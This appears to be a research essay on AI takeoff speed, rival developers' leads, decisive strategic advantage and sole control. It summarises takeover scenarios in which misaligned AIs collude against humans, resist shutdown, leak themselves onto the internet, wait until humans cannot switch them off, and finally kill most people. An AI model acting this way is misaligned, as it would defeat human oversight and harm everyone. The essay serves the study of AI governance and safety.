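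Rivals also have unreleased models, so the real lead depends on how much longer one company keeps its models private than the other. Suppose the leader's public model is two months ahead, and the leader keeps its best work private for six months while the follower does so for one. The real lead is then 2 + 6 − 1 = 7 months. If the follower keeps its work private for longer than the leader does, the real lead is shorter than two months and may even be negative. Public rankings can therefore overstate or understate a lead. A leader that stopped selling its AI and used it only internally, as in *Paths to singleton*, would appear from outside to be falling behind.

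### Whether AI research feeds a lead

In Bostrom's account, feedback widens a project's lead after the crossover. This feedback could begin earlier at AI companies, as they use their models to do AI research. Its effect on a lead depends on who benefits.

If a company's models speed up its own research and nobody else has models that are nearly as good, the company finds more ideas and pulls away from its rivals. If three companies have models of about the same quality and all use them this way, they speed up together, and a leader that is two months ahead stays about two months ahead. But the takeoff's length, *T*, gets shorter while the lead, *L*, stays the same, so those two months cover a larger part of the takeoff. Even feedback that helps every company equally could therefore bring the world closer to a takeoff in which the leader finishes alone.

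The public scores allow only a rough check. OpenAI's best score on Epoch's index rose by 4.7 points in the roughly four months from August to December 2025, and by another 6.6 points in the slightly longer period to late April 2026. The difference may be an acceleration, but it could just as easily be noise, because each score is uncertain by several points. A point on the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of research. The Decoder remarks that each new leader now improves on the last by less than in the GPT-4 era, but that the improvements come faster.

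If one company had a strong feedback loop that its rivals lacked, and released what the loop produced, its public lead should have widened. Instead, Anthropic matched OpenAI's best model in seven weeks. So up to the middle of 2026, the rankings show no sign of a loop strong enough to separate one developer from the rest. They could miss a loop that has only just begun, or one whose products the company keeps to itself.

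### Whether rivals would wait

Everything so far assumes that the followers just keep working. A state that expects to lose might instead attack the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, proposes a form of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if that fails, by striking its data centres. The threat is meant to deter every state from making such a bid.

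Even modest sabotage would matter when leads are short. A cyberattack that sets the leader back two months would erase a two-month lead. Other delays also shorten a lead. Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to keep a healthy lead so that they have some margin for error in a dangerous period, but a leader that uses one month of a two-month lead for safety tests has only one month left.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for the United States racing to superintelligence undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this. If so, China and Russia understand it too, and have a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeds. They wouldn't need spies to learn of the danger, because a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled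 on the Manhattan Project in 2024, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has publicly called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

Katzke and Futerman argue that fear of nuclear retaliation might not hold these rivals back. A rival might expect to keep the war limited, for example by attacking data centres and chip factories with only cyber or conventional weapons. It might prefer the risk of retaliation to the certainty of permanently losing its nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman think the option of a non-nuclear attack makes pre-emption more likely, since the attacker would be less afraid of the response.

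They allow three exceptions. A state can race safely if its rivals don't realize how important superintelligence is, if it can keep its project secret, or if its rivals believe they can still win the race. They dismiss ignorance because it contradicts the assumption behind racing, and secrecy because a project that large would be too hard to hide. In the remaining case, a close race, they note that the state might not win.

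A lead can be too long as well as too short. A two-year lead might be decisive, but it would give rivals a motive to attack and plenty of time to do so. A two-week lead would not alarm rivals, but it probably wouldn't win anything either. The safest lead for an actor seeking a decisive advantage is large but looks small from outside, and public rankings would miss it.

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on rivals believing that AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats the premise that such an AI can be built, even for a modern superpower, as one that needs its own defence. A government that doubts this premise has much less reason to race or to bomb anybody. Katzke and Futerman agree that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up militarily.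 They assume a decisive advantage only in order to criticize people who believe in one. Their conclusion therefore holds if governments share that belief, which they may not.

Neither superpower attacked the other's project in any of Bostrom's six races, even during the American nuclear monopoly. But in 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post suggested the same method for stopping a small group from gaining a strategic advantage through AI. The raid shows that states will pre-empt a weak country, while the six races suggest that they hesitate to pre-empt a strong one. Neither example involved a technology that governments expected to end their independence within months, which is the situation *Superintelligence Strategy* considers.

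A government also has to notice the lead in time. Bostrom expected projects that need a lot of physical equipment to be easier to monitor. A large data centre is hard to hide, but observers can't tell from the outside whether the model in it is two weeks or nine months ahead. Rivals also have to carry out any sabotage before the takeoff ends. They would have time to do so during a three-year takeoff, but with a one-week takeoff they would have to attack on suspicion before it started.

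Measured gaps between countries suggest that 2026 is best described as a close race. The highest-scoring Chinese model on Epoch's index in June was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, which scored about as well as Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. If the Chinese government expected takeoff to last ten years, it could reasonably consider a six-month gap small. If it came to expect a one-month takeoff, the same gap would mean that the other side would finish before China began, and China would no longer have reason to wait.

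## All the combinations, and what bundling does to a risk estimate

A race as close as this one could end in several ways. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, compared seven published takeover stories and treated speed and polarity as separate variables. For speed, they ask whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest. For polarity, they ask whether one AI system takes over or many do. (They also compare the AIs' unwanted goals, which don't affect the links at issue here.)

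A takeoff may or may not include a sudden jump in capability, and it may involve one leading AI or many. Each of the four combinations has at least one story. In the classic "brain-in-a-box" story, a single system quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In Critch's "Flash economy", several systems become superintelligent within a few months of one breakthrough. Of the five stories without a jump, four involve many AIs: the two halves of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a later story of his, and Critch's account of automated companies that trade with one another. In the fifth, Kokotajlo's soft takeoff, a single AI buys more hardware than its rivals, spends more effort on improving itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat everyone.

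Clarke and Martin think polarity depends partly on takeoff speed. In the comments on their post, they expect a faster takeoff to speed up AI research more than it speeds up the sharing of discoveries, much as a commenter had suggested to Kokotajlo. They therefore think a faster takeoff would make a multipolar outcome less likely, though they call the size of the effect highly uncertain.

They are also unsure how big an advantage one system would need, the question that divided Katja Grace and Kokotajlo. They cite Hitler against the view that it would need a large share of the world's resources, since he had a tiny share in 1920 and could cause a global catastrophe twenty years later. His case shows how quickly a small group can gain power, but it is weak evidence about sole control, since he lost the war.

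### The eight combinations

Their scheme has no separate variable for a DSA. Adding one gives eight combinations, which need fixed meanings before anyone can classify a story:

- A takeoff is fast here if AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in about a year or less. Bostrom's own limit of days or weeks would exclude most of the detailed recent scenarios.
- An actor has a DSA if it could take over the world whatever the others did, and it must have had that ability before anybody ruled. Without the word "before", the question would be almost pointless, because a singleton has something very close to a DSA by definition.
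- An outcome is unipolar if one actor ends up dominant, however that came about.

The least familiar combination is a fast takeoff that ends with one ruler even though nobody had a DSA beforehand. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, comes close. In late 2027, China's leading project is about three months behind the leading American company. In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States keeps racing, and by mid-2028 that company's AI, Agent-5, is far beyond the best humans in every field. Agent-5 could attempt a coup then, but it holds back because humans could probably still switch it off.

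Both countries' AIs have goals that their makers didn't intend, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. By 2029 both countries have huge numbers of new weapons. The AIs then propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces both of them. The governments think it will serve both nations, but it has the goals of the two AIs and no rival, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

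In *AI 2027*, one machine ends up ruling the world because two rival AIs merge. The scenario leaves open whether Agent-5 could have beaten its rival, and says only that the AIs didn't want to fight each other. If Agent-5 could have won, the scenario belongs with those in which somebody has a DSA before one machine rules. The classification also depends on who can hold a DSA. Bostrom allows coalitions to hold one, and on that view the two AIs may have held a DSA together before they merged.

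The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a clearer case. It changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027* by giving the leading American company two strong competitors only a month behind and having the company's misaligned AI, Agent-4, resist being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and about a month later China, which had been six months behind, is ahead. Agent-4 then leaks itself onto the internet and offers help to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen start using it.

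By November 2027, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent. They would probably lose an all-out war against the United States and its AI, Elara-3, but could do terrible damage. So the three AIs negotiate a deal that gives the Chinese AI half of space and Agent-4 a quarter, while Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies. They build another Consensus-1 to enforce both this split and a public arms-control treaty, and by the end of 2028 it runs on most of the world's AI chips.

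Nobody in this story could be sure of taking over the world. If a DSA requires only a better-than-even chance, the United States arguably had one, though winning a war falls short of ruling everybody. The outcome is unipolar because an AI enforces the treaty on all the parties.

The AIs in "Flash economy" strike a similar bargain, dividing the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors to avoid conflict, but no enforcer stands above them. Clarke and Martin count this as locking in a *multi*polar world. If the agreement itself could permanently stop every challenger, Bostrom might call it a singleton too.

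Treaties like this may be hard to get. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese diplomats consider a pause, a joint project and an international regulator. Their engineers think reliable verification is possible, but neither government is convinced, and neither wants to seem to give in, so they do nothing. In the 2026 scenario, the treaty requires shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing for several months.

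Published stories rarely contain a DSA that nobody uses, perhaps because a story in which the strongest party does nothing has no obvious ending. *AI 2027* has a period like this in late 2029, when everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them, but Consensus-1 waits because its chance of success keeps rising. The example is imperfect because Consensus-1 has already captured most political institutions, and a reader could reasonably say that it rules. The best slow-takeoff example is the scenario in the comment on Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, where several AGIs could each take over at a different time but let their chances pass.

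The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a slow takeoff without a dominant actor, and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China act together to delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Rodriguez and Cox describe a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible.

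The economy would still roughly double every year under this plan. A takeoff that lasts a decade could therefore be fast by Christiano's definition, unless output had first doubled over a four-year period. The plan would also move the world towards unipolarity if the deal gave one authority the power to stop anyone from breaking it.

| Takeoff | DSA first? | One ruler? | Ruled out by definition, or only unlikely? | Scenario that fits |
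|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Yes | Yes | Not ruled out. Hanson and Christiano think it unlikely. | Brain-in-a-box |
| Fast | Yes | No | Not ruled out if the holder doesn't use its advantage. Bostrom thinks it would probably use it. | *AI 2027* in late 2029, loosely |
| Fast | No | Yes | Ruled out if "unipolar" means that somebody used a DSA, or if the treaty's founders count as joint holders. Otherwise possible but hard to arrange. | *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* |
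| Fast | No | No | Nearly ruled out if a takeoff ends only when an AI can control civilization. Bostrom thinks it unlikely if the takeoff lasts days. | Flash economy |
| Slow | Yes | Yes | Ruled out if "slow" or "soft" means that nobody gets far ahead. Christiano thinks it unlikely for a company. | Kokotajlo's soft takeoff |
| Slow | Yes | No | Ruled out on the same meaning of "slow". Otherwise it needs a holder that holds back. | Several AGIs that let their chances pass |
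| Slow | No | Yes | Ruled out if "unipolar" means that somebody used a DSA, or if the founders count as joint holders. | Bostrom's world republic, founded by treaty |
| Slow | No | No | Not ruled out. Bostrom expects a singleton eventually. | *AI 2040* |

The definitions above rule out none of the eight combinations. Other definitions rule some of them out, and a writer who uses one of those may never notice the omission.

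### An example with invented numbers

Bundling the terms can also distort a probability estimate. Nobody has reliable figures for these events, so the numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic.

A forecaster puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 0.4, the chance that some project then gains a decisive lead at 0.7, and the chance that this project then ends up in sole control at 0.8. By her estimates, the chance of sole control by this route is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224.

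A colleague has the same beliefs as her, but by "fast takeoff" he means a foom, in which one system pulls far ahead of the rest. With her numbers, the chance of a foom is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If he then multiplies by 0.7 for the lead, he counts the lead twice, and his estimate drops to 0.28 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.157.

Another colleague starts from her 0.4 but assumes that a fast takeoff always produces a decisive lead. He multiplies only by 0.8 and gets 0.32, which is twice the lowest estimate. None of the three knows anything about the world that the others don't. If they published only their final numbers, readers would think they disagreed about the risk.

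All three estimates also leave out the slow route. The forecaster puts the chance of a takeoff that isn't fast at 0.6. Suppose the chance of a decisive lead is then only 0.1, and the chance of sole control given a lead is still 0.8. This route adds 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.048, for a total of 0.272. With the 30 percent chance of a DSA that Kokotajlo defended in 2019 in place of 0.1, the slow route would add 0.144.

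| Method | Calculation | Chance of sole control |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route, each step counted once | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.224 |
| Lead counted twice | 0.28 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.157 |
| Lead assumed | 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Fast and slow routes | 0.224 + 0.048 | 0.272 |

The 0.272 total still excludes sole control that comes about through a treaty. With these numbers, the chance that nobody gains a decisive lead is 0.66, with 0.12 from fast takeoffs and 0.54 from slow ones. If one in twenty of those cases ended with an enforcer like Consensus-1, the total would rise by 0.033 to 0.305. The original estimate of 0.224 would then leave out more than a quarter of the chance of sole control.

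Bundling can also make a forecaster update in the wrong direction. Suppose somebody publishes a method that lets any large laboratory's AI improve itself very quickly. The forecaster raises her chance of a fast takeoff from 0.4 to 0.6, but she lowers the chance of a decisive lead in a fast takeoff from 0.7 to 0.4 because every laboratory now has the method. Her estimate for the fast route falls to 0.192 and her estimate for the slow route falls to 0.032, so the total falls from 0.272 to 0.224. The colleague who assumes that a fast takeoff always produces a decisive lead raises their estimate from 0.32 to 0.48 on the same news.

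Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, estimate the chance of a single winner without using the speed of takeoff at all. In their model, the follower begins its takeoff some time after the leader, and both takeoffs last equally long. After its takeoff, the leader needs time to prepare an attack and the follower needs time to prepare a defence. The length of the takeoff delays both equally, so it cancels out. The leader wins if

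attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the average lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. Assuming modest uncertainty, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 percent. If the lag is instead 60 days and an attack takes 6, while a defence still takes 3, a single winner is almost certain.

The cancellation assumes that a follower can't defend itself at all until its takeoff is over. If it could defend itself earlier, the length of the takeoff would matter again, as it does in the formula for the leader's window. Speed could also matter if, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect, very advanced AIs need less time for both attack and defence.

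The paper's model also predicts a single winner whenever attacks are quicker to prepare than defences, even with no lag. But two level rivals might attack at the same moment, as in the first-strike game, and ruin each other. Still, the model replaces a vague question about takeoff speed with three lengths of time that people could investigate separately. The paper illustrates this with someone who expects a lag of months and attacks and defences that take days, and whose estimates put the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or more. The matching figure in the invented example, for a decisive lead followed by sole control, is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

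### Sole control and catastrophe

The chance of sole control is also different from the chance of a catastrophe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that one AGI in ten has values aligned with humanity's. If a single AGI defeats the others, people have roughly a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. They tentatively conclude that a multipolar outcome is safer, though they accept that a long war between AIs could kill human bystanders. Someone who thinks such wars are likely could reach the opposite conclusion without changing any of the probabilities above.

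Clarke and Martin report a survey of AI safety and governance researchers that gives a rough idea of how much the bundle leaves out. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, the researchers estimated how likely different scenarios were to have been the cause. On average they gave 16 percent to a brain-in-a-box superintelligence and a combined 34 percent to the two halves of *What failure looks like*, where many AIs take over gradually or after a breakdown. War and misuse got 26 percent, and other causes got 25 percent. (The averages sum to 101 because of rounding.) Some of the "other" answers were variants of the named scenarios. Even so, a forecaster who estimated only the brain-in-a-box scenario would leave out most of what these researchers worried about.

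Bundling has also affected policy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular together in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Combined with the existing rivalry with China, these ideas led to a strategy of building AGI first, almost regardless of the consequences.

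That strategy depends mostly on the third idea. Evidence that AI is improving quickly doesn't establish that idea, though such evidence is much easier to collect than evidence about what a lead would be worth.

### Replacing the words

One response is to drop the terms "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff". According to a 2026 proposal, even Christiano's precise definition draws an arbitrary line, since it is unclear why anyone should reason separately about worlds where output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The terms also carry undefended assumptions, for example that in a slow takeoff people will notice the danger or alignment will be easier.

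The proposal is to name milestones instead and forecast when each will happen, or how much time will pass between them. The milestones are automating coding, all AI research and nearly the whole economy, and then increasing the Earth's energy output a thousandfold.

A reply agreed that "fast" and "slow" are bad names but defended the distinction behind them. People have disagreed for about ten years over whether AI progress will be smooth or sharp, and this is one of the main reasons they disagree about AI safety. The reply warned that exchanging predicted dates would replace an argument about how AI works with shallow forecasting.

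This seems a fair warning. Two people could both expect AI to automate all AI research in 2030, one through steady improvement until then and the other through a sudden breakthrough that year. They would want different precautions, and the date wouldn't show why. But milestones are better for a calculation like the one above, because everyone can check whether a date was right.

Another complaint is that "slow takeoff" sounds like one that takes a long time. Christiano used the term for a smooth takeoff, which could easily be over sooner than a sharp one because AI helps to build better AI all along. In a sharp takeoff, AI may contribute little to AI research until near the end. Officials who are new to the subject could hear "slow" and conclude that they have plenty of time. The suggested alternatives are "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

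"Soft" and "hard" would be a poor choice for anyone trying to keep the terms apart. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff is local by definition, so "hard" would again include a lead. "Smooth" and "sharp" avoid that problem but don't specify duration. In one commenter's example, the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³ calculations to train and superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Developers could get from one to the other in about a year just by using more computers, without any sudden jump in capability.

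Another commenter thought no pair of opposite terms would work, because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. That commenter preferred to name a start and an end and estimate the time between them, for example from when senior officials realize what is coming to when AIs could take over if they wanted to.

None of these replacements covers rivals, but dated milestones could if forecasters gave dates for each project. Suppose the leader automates AI research in March and reaches superintelligence in December, and the runner-up automates AI research in May. The takeoff lasts nine months and the lead is two months. The forecaster would then have to give a separate probability that a two-month lead is enough to take over the world.
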